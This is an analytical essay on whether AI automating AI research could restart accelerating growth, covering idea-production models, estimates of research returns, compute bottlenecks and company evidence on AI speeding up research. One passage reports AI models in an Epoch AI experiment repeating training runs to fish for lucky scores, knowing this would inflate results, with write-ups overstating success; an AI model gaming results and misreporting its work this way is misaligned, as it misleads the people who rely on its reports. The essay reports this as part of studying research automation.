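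These results conflict with Bloom and colleagues less than the titles suggest, because the two groups measure different things. Suppose inventors with a stock of 100 ideas add 10 a year, and later, with the same effort and a stock of 400, they add 20. Their yearly output has doubled, but the stock's growth rate has fallen from 10 percent to 5. New ideas have become easier to find, even though steady percentage growth is harder to sustain. Any *β* between 0 and 1 gives this result. Jones's economy-wide estimate of 3 implies that the yearly number of new ideas should have fallen too, which the patent evidence contradicts.

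Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the unpatented ones may matter more and be getting scarcer. Their figures also show what happened when firms spent more, but not whether the spending caused it. Still, the figures are a good reason to doubt that a shortage of ideas fully explains slow growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests another possibility, that ideas have become harder to sell.

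Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, accept that research has become less productive but attribute about 40 percent of the decline to inventors working on less similar problems and so learning less from one another. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents on the same day. The rate of such collisions has since fallen by more than 98 percent, and the text of more than 11 million patents shows that inventions have become less alike. The 40 percent figure depends on a simplified model. A cruder way of comparing the texts shows inventions becoming more alike, but Ganguli and colleagues chose their method by testing several against patents that examiners had judged to cover the same invention.

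They also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that as research expands, it draws in less able people, which lowers average productivity until the expansion stops. If this accounts for a large part of the decline, ideas themselves may not be getting much harder to find.

### Gordon's great inventions

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the slowdown occurred because the most important inventions came between 1870 and 1970. An American household in 1870 typically carried its water, burned wood or coal and travelled no faster than a horse or a train. A century later most homes had electricity, running water, a telephone and a car, and antibiotics had made many infections curable. Inventions since 1970 have mostly changed entertainment, communication and information processing, which make up a smaller part of life.

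Many of these gains could happen only once, such as those from giving cities clean water and moving people from farms to cities. By Gordon's figures, output per person grew about 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.4 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.8 percent afterwards. The part of growth not explained by more capital, education and work fell by about two thirds after 1970. On these numbers, growth rose temporarily in the twentieth century, which a long-run average of 2 percent does not show.

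*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas have always been getting harder to find, but people have usually got better at finding them even faster. On this view, acceleration is the normal pattern and the past 50 years are the exception. This is a good answer to anyone who treats slow growth as natural. But the old pattern may have depended on a population feedback loop that no longer works. If so, there is no reason to expect acceleration to return by itself.

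A better reply to Gordon is that even if an invention can't be repeated, something just as important may follow it. Someone in 1870 could have said just as fairly that people could replace muscle with steam only once, and would have missed electricity. Gordon's history is persuasive about why growth slowed after 1970, but a list of past inventions is weak evidence about future ones. Mokyr has long made a more specific argument against Gordon, that better instruments and computers will speed up science. But scientists' tools have improved steadily for a century, with additions such as DNA sequencers and the internet, and growth has not risen.

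### A finished event or a pause

The same history fits two interpretations. The acceleration may have been a single event, in which the world moved from slow to fast growth, people had fewer children and the easiest gains were used up. Or it may have paused because higher output no longer led to more researchers, in which case it could resume if something else increased their number.

Alexander suggested that AI could do this. People once turned wealth into researchers by feeding more children, and now they do it by sending more of them to university, which cannot go on indefinitely. If computers could do research, a richer society could buy more of them, and they would not need to be much cleverer than people for this to work.

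Tom Davidson developed the argument while working on *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Roodman's curve depends on the assumption that more output leads to more people, which has not been true in the leading economies since about 1880. Without that assumption, models like Jones's fit both the old acceleration and the later steady growth, and they predict that growth will gradually slow as population levels off. Davidson trusts that forecast by default, but if AI systems can replace researchers, he expects more output to lead to more minds again, restoring the feedback loop.

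Roodman points out that growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided that rising output pays for enough additional research. Whether that happens depends on how strong this feedback loop is compared with how fast ideas get harder to find.

Davidson does not think we can use past growth to predict when the loop will close. Roodman's curve assumes that the loop is already working, so it predicted growth of about 7 percent in 2020, and it puts the first year of 30 percent growth around 2043. When Davidson made the curve match the world's recent growth of 3.5 percent, that date moved to about 2075. Matching the 2 percent growth of the richest countries moved it to 2110 or later. AI might also arrive earlier or later than any of these dates, for reasons unrelated to past output.

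The most direct evidence against the second reading would be a large increase in machine research with little effect on technology. In Jones's equation, ten times as many researchers should at first make a technology improve up to ten times as fast, less whatever they waste by duplicating one another's work. If AI systems came to supply that much research on, say, chip design, and chips improved no faster, then either the systems were not really replacing researchers or researchers were not what progress lacked. The results of Fort and colleagues make the second possibility more credible. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws the same connection, since an army of AI researchers is the obvious remedy only if the shortage is in research. (Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works for the group.)

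Past automation is a further reason for doubt. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if Americans had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Yet growth did not accelerate. Their explanation is that production depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. For example, if a project has ten stages of a month each and machines make nine of them instantaneous, the project still takes a month.

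When they project this model forward, growth does speed up, because automation leads to ideas that allow more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. The numbers are preliminary and rest partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks people had automated in each year.

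The gap between these two projections shows that the steady growth of the past is little help in deciding which reading is right. Income statistics may also be slow to show the answer. If growth rose evenly from 2 percent now to 2.5 percent in 2075, incomes in 2046 would be only about 2 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent, and a single recession could hide a difference of that size.

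## How an AI research feedback loop differs from earlier ones

If AI systems can replace researchers, higher output could again lead to more minds working on new technology, as it did when births rose with income. Whether progress would then speed up or fade depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes and how much it adds. The table compares the AI research loop with three older ones.

| Loop | What feeds back | Generation time | What limits it | Are humans a necessary step? |
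|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | More people have more ideas, which raise output and support more people | About 25 years, from one human generation to the next | Land, and smaller families as incomes rise | Yes, because people are what the loop produces |
| Scientific knowledge | Theory improves techniques, which help to improve theory | Often decades, such as the 35 years from Carnot's question to Rankine's manual | The number of trained people, and ideas that get harder to find | Yes |
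| Machines that make machines | Machines make parts for more machines | Months to years, for a factory or chip plant | Materials, energy and building time | Yes so far, for design and much of the labour |
| AI research | Better AI software does more research on AI software | Seconds for small changes to the program around a model, three months or more to train a large one | Computing power, data, tasks AI cannot do, and ideas that get harder to find | Yes in 2026, but not if AI comes to do all the research |

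Technology has often helped to improve itself. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI may take over more of the work than earlier technologies did. A chip design tool speeds up one part of an engineer's job, while AI systems could eventually do all of it.

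The research workforce could then grow much faster than any human one. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. If AI did all the research and its software became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the same chips could run 100 times as many AI researchers after five years. Companies can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips must first be manufactured. Most recent studies therefore examine a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates with a fixed amount of computing hardware.

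Growing 2.5-fold every year is still steady exponential growth. The growth rate rises only if each software improvement speeds up research by more than the added difficulty of finding the next one slows it down.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose *S* is the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do with it. *E* is the total research effort so far. Two equations describe the loop:

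*S* = *E*^*r*

d*E*/d*t* = *S*

The first defines *r*, the returns to research, as the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total effort. The second adds the feedback, since research effort accumulates faster when the software is better. (Both quantities start at 1, in suitable units.)

To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much additional research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so the research goes twice as fast. Each doubling takes

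2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. This is less than 1 only if *r* is greater than 1.

With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, done at twice the speed, so it takes about 11 percent less time. With *r* at 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and about 35 percent more time. If the first doubling takes a year, the total times are:

| Improvement in software | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
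|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 16-fold | 6.6 years | 4 years | 3.4 years |
| 1,024-fold | 53 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| About a millionfold | 1,100 years | 20 years | 8.3 years |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 9.2 years |

When *r* is below 1, the feedback loop would still keep research going much faster than people could alone, but progress would slow down. If *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take 1.35 times as long as the last with the loop, compared with 2.7 times with a fixed number of human researchers.

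An *r* of 1.2 implies a weaker feedback than the one in Roodman's model of world output. Each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 12 percent, whereas each doubling of the economy in Roodman's model raised it by 46 percent. *r* would have to be about 2.2 to match that. The AI research loop could still produce much faster change because its first doubling might take months, while the world economy once took centuries to double.

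### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the number of times software efficiency doubles in a year by the number of times research effort doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson popularised this approach in 2025 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, with estimates ranging from 1 to 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these with other published estimates and adds a new one, dated 27 October 2026. Three of the other estimates come from Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2024, from Davidson and Tom Houlden in 2025, and from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

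| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

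Most central values are above 1, but most ranges include 1. Tadepalli's range runs from 0.45, at which each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the last, to 2.52, at which each would take 34 percent less time than the last. At 2.52, infinitely many doublings would take about three times as long as the first.

Tadepalli measures how efficiently trained AI models run, because that determines how many AI systems can do research on a given set of chips. Most earlier estimates used training efficiency instead. Tadepalli assumes that running efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year and research staff 1.24 times, so efficiency doubles about 1.07 times for each doubling of staff. Measurements of how fast running efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, which is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate.

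The second number is also doubtful because it counts only staff, and AI companies' spending on computing has grown faster than their headcount. Using OpenAI's figures, Ho and Whitfill give computing about two thirds of the weight in research effort, which makes total effort double about 1.66 times a year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by that figure gives an *r* of about 0.8. But company figures leave out the academic research that the companies use. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*.

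Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equations hold for such an extreme case. Economists developed them for research workforces that grow a few percent a year, and they put no limit on how much work people can do in parallel. Under them, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers must wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they achieve.

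All these estimates describe a loop in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of the loop when humans and AI both do research, as they do now, by multiplying the strengths of its links. If 1 percent better algorithms make AI 0.8 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability speeds up research by 0.9 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.72. The paper then adds the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. One weak link can therefore stop the acceleration even if the others are strong.

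One rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. For the acceleration of AI research to sustain itself, each one-point gain on the index would have to make that research at least 15 percent more productive. Since AI coding agents appeared, each point has added an estimated 9 percent, though the effect seems to be growing. On that estimate, AI was speeding up research in September 2026, but not yet by enough to reach the threshold.

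### Ord on generation time

The equations for *S* and *E* assume that each tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord drops this assumption in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (28 August 2026).

Suppose each trip around the loop takes a year and increases an AI system's capability by the square of its current level. If capability starts at 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fifth year. Capability grows far faster than exponentially, but it is finite after any number of years. If it instead grew continuously, at a yearly rate equal to its square, it would reach infinity after one year, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2. Roodman made a similar point about generations of investment in the world economy.

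Infinite growth in finite time therefore requires infinitely many trips, so the generation time has to fall quickly towards zero. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many trips fit into two years. If the second trip instead takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, about 12,400 trips fit into the first ten years, and the number stays finite over any finite period. Ord shows that when the generation time falls fast enough, capability becomes infinite even if each trip adds only the same fixed amount.

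A falling doubling time is therefore not enough for growth to reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose capability grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, capability would be about 310 times as high after a year and the doubling time would keep shrinking, but capability would remain finite at every date. Some continuous models also grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity, but Ord finds only a narrow set of these. In a loop with separate steps, accelerating growth normally stays finite.

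Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can keep falling towards zero. Some parts of AI development, such as inventing a new way to make chips, take decades. An AI system can redesign the program around itself in seconds, but these gains will probably run out if the underlying model stays the same. Training a large model takes three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the *r* = 1.2 example, the doubling time falls to three months after about seven years. If every doubling required a new three-month training run, growth would stop accelerating at that point and continue at 16-fold a year.

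Developers may be able to shorten this delay by using more efficient training methods, a possibility Eth and Davidson considered, or by improving a model repeatedly after its main training run. Ord expects that some minimum delay would remain. In his scenario, growth goes from a steady human-driven rate to a much higher steady rate as machines take over, and eventually levels off. Growth accelerates only during the change between the two rates.

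This scenario resembles one of Hanson's steps more than von Foerster's curve. It would also be hard to recognise while it was happening, because a few years of measurements cannot show whether the generation time will keep falling. Acceleration can matter even if it eventually stops. Ord points out that a one-time, tenfold increase in speed would compress a decade of progress into each year.

### Computing power for experiments

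AI research involves testing ideas by training models, and with a fixed number of chips, researchers can run only so many tests. Extra AI researchers might then spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, which measures how much firms shift from one to the other when relative prices change. If it is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to computing prices leads a firm to use 2 percent more computing per worker. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, computing eventually limits the loop, and progress can accelerate only if a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion anyway.

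The estimate comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity of 2.58 suggests that researchers and computing can easily replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, which counts experiments close to the size of a company's largest AI models. Those AI models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers would bring no extra progress without more large experiments.

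It is hard to tell from the data which result is right. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing went to research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This makes the number of large experiments constant in their data, even though it is one of the inputs whose effect they are trying to estimate. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first result is based on better data but doesn't account for the possibility that larger models require larger experiments.

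Henry Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's XLab, describes evidence that small experiments often cannot show what will work at full size. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, he reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing to find and test. AI researchers might get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, but they would have to discover how with the computing they already had.

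A middle case would still weaken the loop considerably. If computing accounts for two thirds of research effort and researchers for the rest, and the two combine in the simplest standard way, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 26 percent. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective value of *r* to a third of its original value, which puts all their central estimates below 1. Progress would accelerate only if the original *r* exceeded 3, which is near the top of their range for language models.

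Software research could still speed up greatly even if computing is limited. In one standard formula that Davidson discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Under this formula, adding researchers alone could not produce infinite growth, but a year of progress at the present rate would take about 12 days. Limited computing is therefore a stronger objection to a lasting acceleration than to a short period of very rapid research.

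### Tasks that resist automation

Another possible bottleneck is work that AI cannot do at all. In the simple loop, quality and quantity are interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. But to use Tadepalli's example, it is hard to believe that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

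Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest, research can become at most ten times as fast when no task can substitute for another, however many AI systems are used. With the moderate substitution Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times as fast.

For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the remaining tasks quickly and also become more efficient at the tasks it can already do. People remain the bottleneck if AI only becomes more efficient. If it only gains new abilities, the same chips are spread over more tasks without adding any researchers. The published values of *r* mostly concern efficiency, so an *r* above 1 is not enough for acceleration to continue.

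Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking over tasks from tests by the research group METR. These measure the length of task that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Even counting only progress from software, AI is taking over tasks more than three times as fast as an acceleration requires, though the range of uncertainty again includes rates too slow for one.

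Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations run with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs come from sparse and disputed data. Slow gains in efficiency were the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations, which suggests that tasks resistant to automation may be less of an obstacle than they seem. But this result depends on the assumption that a task's length is a good guide to whether AI can do it. METR's tests cover 96 tasks, mostly in software and research. AI might complete such tasks at any length and still be poor at choosing what to investigate.

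### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Diminishing returns and bottlenecks are also central to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad argues that the prediction of a long period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim, and that its proponents have not offered strong enough evidence for it. Physical resources limit how much computing anyone can build, and intelligence may grow much more slowly than the inputs that produce it.

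The estimates of *r* already account for ideas getting harder to find, which answers part of this argument. But Thorstad is right that a feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration, and estimates of *r* that range from 0.45 to 2.52 are not extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad supports the last argument with cases in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Chess is one of them, but whether its gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third each year. Ord argues that there may be no fact about which scale is natural for intelligence.

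This makes Thorstad's chess evidence less decisive, but it creates an equal problem for people who say that intelligence is growing exponentially. Measuring how much research AI can do avoids the problem, but Ord notes that growth in efficiency produces a "labour explosion", with many more AI workers who need not be any smarter. An *r* well above 1 would therefore support only the weaker claim that research will speed up, not the claim about intelligence that Thorstad mainly disputes.

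The limit on total improvement is a serious problem for the weaker claim too. In the simple model with *r* at 1.2, software has to become a million times as efficient before its growth rate rises tenfold. With *r* at 1.9, about 130 times is enough. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time for a model with the abilities of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A 130-fold gain therefore seems plausible, but nobody knows whether another millionfold improvement is possible on the same chips. If *r* is only slightly above 1, the loop could run out of possible improvements before it had accelerated much.

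### Faster AI research and faster economic growth

Rapid progress in AI software could have only a modest effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might get much better at making AI algorithms more efficient, where a computer can test the results quickly, without becoming much better at nursing, building or running a company. The research loop could then speed up for years before economic growth changed noticeably.

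Even AI with broad abilities might speed up income growth only temporarily. Suppose AI takes over half the work in an economy and makes it practically free, while the other half still takes as much human labour as before. If all the workers move to that second half, output can at most double. A doubling spread over ten years would add about seven percentage points to annual growth, which would then fall back unless AI took over more work or sped up invention.

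Science also depends on laboratories, materials and time. One formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assigns about 70 percent of the weight in research to thinking and the rest to physical work and equipment. By that formula, a thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories would raise research effort about 126-fold. That estimate is generous if some experiments cannot go faster. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology much, because researchers would still need time to run experiments and build new supply chains.

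In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at roughly 30 percent a year instead of 3. Their main argument is about machines doing work throughout the economy, and it doesn't require AI to keep improving its own software. If computers and robots could replace workers in most jobs, higher output would pay for more machines, which would restore the feedback in Kremer's population loop. Rapid automation would itself also produce a burst of extra output.

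Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody could justify high confidence in it. They left open, among other questions, how strictly governments would regulate AI and how far physical bottlenecks would slow production.

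Economic growth could therefore accelerate with *r* below 1, if people kept building more computers and robots. Companies could also develop far better AI while rules, construction times or a lack of suitable robots held the economy back. Each process would probably help the other, since better AI could raise output and higher output could pay for the chips that AI researchers lacked. But once the loop depends on new chips, each cycle includes building data centres and chip plants, which takes years.

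## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

People who say that AI is already improving itself may mean that AI does much of the work in AI research, that the research goes faster as a result, or that each gain makes the next one come sooner. Only the last is a self-accelerating loop. A laboratory could give nine tenths of its tasks to AI and barely speed up if the remaining tenth took most of the time. It could also double its speed once and never speed up again. Altman's claim that the singularity has arrived is hard to assess partly because the evidence is mostly about how much of the work AI does.

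### How much of the work AI does

AI companies have the best records of how their own researchers use AI. Anthropic published some of its figures in *When AI builds itself*, and OpenAI published some of its own in *Research acceleration* in September 2026.

| Company | Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of new code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Code, whatever its importance |
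| Anthropic | Code per engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines of code |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own output, March 2026 | About 4 times what they would produce without AI | The opinions of 130 research staff |
| OpenAI | Running time of AI agents, August 2026 | 3.1 workdays for each human workday | Hours run, whether or not the work was useful |
| OpenAI | Experiments per active experimenter, August 2026 | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Experiments, at a time when computing power was also growing |

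AI clearly does a large share of the work by volume, and that share grew quickly. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025, and until June 2026 OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. These figures are a much weaker measure of the work's value. An agent that runs all night on a hopeless idea still adds to OpenAI's total hours, and Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

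AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But humans had to intervene at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

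People still choose most of the goals. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of more than sixty AI research tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Between January and August 2026, the agents did more of every kind of work, including helping with technical problems and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output.

Anthropic has tried to measure its models' judgement directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 in 51 percent of cases, and the answer from its best model of April 2026 in 64 percent. The results suggest that the models are improving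 at this kind of decision, as far as one Claude model can be trusted to grade another. They do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

### Whether the research goes faster

Slow tasks limit how much a project gains from speeding up others, and Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this to interpret Anthropic's figure of an eightfold rise in code. If coding took up half of the working time, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore implies that people are using more code for each idea. Some of that code would not have been written without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have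 taken a person four years. Such work may be useful without making the central research eight times as fast.

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. The models had to match a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous count, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for this. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance.

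The write-ups made these results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, even though their notes indicated that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all such work carefully, which reduces the time that AI saves. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, scored higher but still did not match it, so having the idea is only part of the difficulty.

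Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers newly submitted to a leading conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

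These tests cover only one training method and two papers, so they can't give a reliable success rate. They also have agents work alone, while in practice a researcher picks the question and an agent does the engineering. A laboratory that works this way could be going much faster even if its agents would fail on their own.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to measure that combined speed. A small team from METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The team compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they had improved between March 2024 and then. The measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)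 gives the main results:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Statistical range (95 percent) | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain it. It also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

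These estimates are hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. The published part relies heavily on test scores for well-specified tasks, which AI does best, and the tests are becoming too easy for the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Still, METR had much better access than any earlier outside group, and it took no payment from Anthropic. Its report is good evidence that research at one leading company has sped up, though the size of the change is quite uncertain.

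The effect on researchers must be larger than the effect on models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. If methods contributed two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

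Finding better methods also takes both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and computing for experiments hasn't increased, researchers have to work nine times as fast (3 × 3) to find methods three times as quickly. Cotra puts the required speedup at four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten times now, because the easier improvements have already been made. These figures are calculated from METR's estimate and some simple assumptions, so they don't confirm that estimate.

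Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times from the newest internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. Such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier staff survey at the company, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people struggle to judge their own speedup. Randomised trials would be better, but METR (2026) has also found it increasingly difficult to run reliable ones.

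Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" it. Gemini 4 Argon had not reached Google's own thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research, according to the model's documentation, cited by the forecasting company FutureSearch. The companies define their thresholds differently, so Google is not necessarily further behind.

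### Whether each gain brings the next one sooner

A single doubling of speed could be a step from one steady rate to another. Suppose progress on some index rises from 14 points a year to 28. If it stays at 28, research has sped up once. If it then rises to 56, each gain may be making the next one easier. The first two years look the same in both cases, and the faster progress METR reports has lasted only about a year.

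The public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem. An Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 found that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In late October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026). On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a few days later. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months, so both models were above the trend. But records on the index come in jumps, and two high scores in one month are not enough to show that the trend has changed.

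*METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on the index also sped up earlier, becoming roughly twice as fast in early 2024. AI can't have done much of the research behind that change, since the best Claude model of March 2024 could complete only software tasks that take a person about four minutes. People doubled the rate mostly without AI, so they may have produced the latest speedup that way too.

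Anthropic offers a different sign of acceleration, the length of the tasks that models can complete. It says this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months in the past. But the company's own three examples, taken a year apart, do not show the doubling time getting shorter:

| Date | Model | Length of task | Average doubling time since the last example |
|---|---|---|---|
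| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | 4 minutes | – |
| A year later | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 1.5 hours | 2.7 months |
| A year after that | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 4 months |

Individual models can be well above or below a trend, so these examples don't prove that progress slowed either. The examples show that the answer depends heavily on which models and dates one compares.

More spending on computing could produce the same rise in scores without AI speeding up research. If every fourfold increase in computing power adds 14 points to an index, a company that increases its computing fourfold each year gains 14 points a year. If money from investors or customers lets it increase computing eightfold each year instead, it gains 21 points a year, even if its researchers never use AI.

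Revenue did grow faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This may not mean that any one company's growth had sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Either way, the companies had more money for chips, staff and training data.

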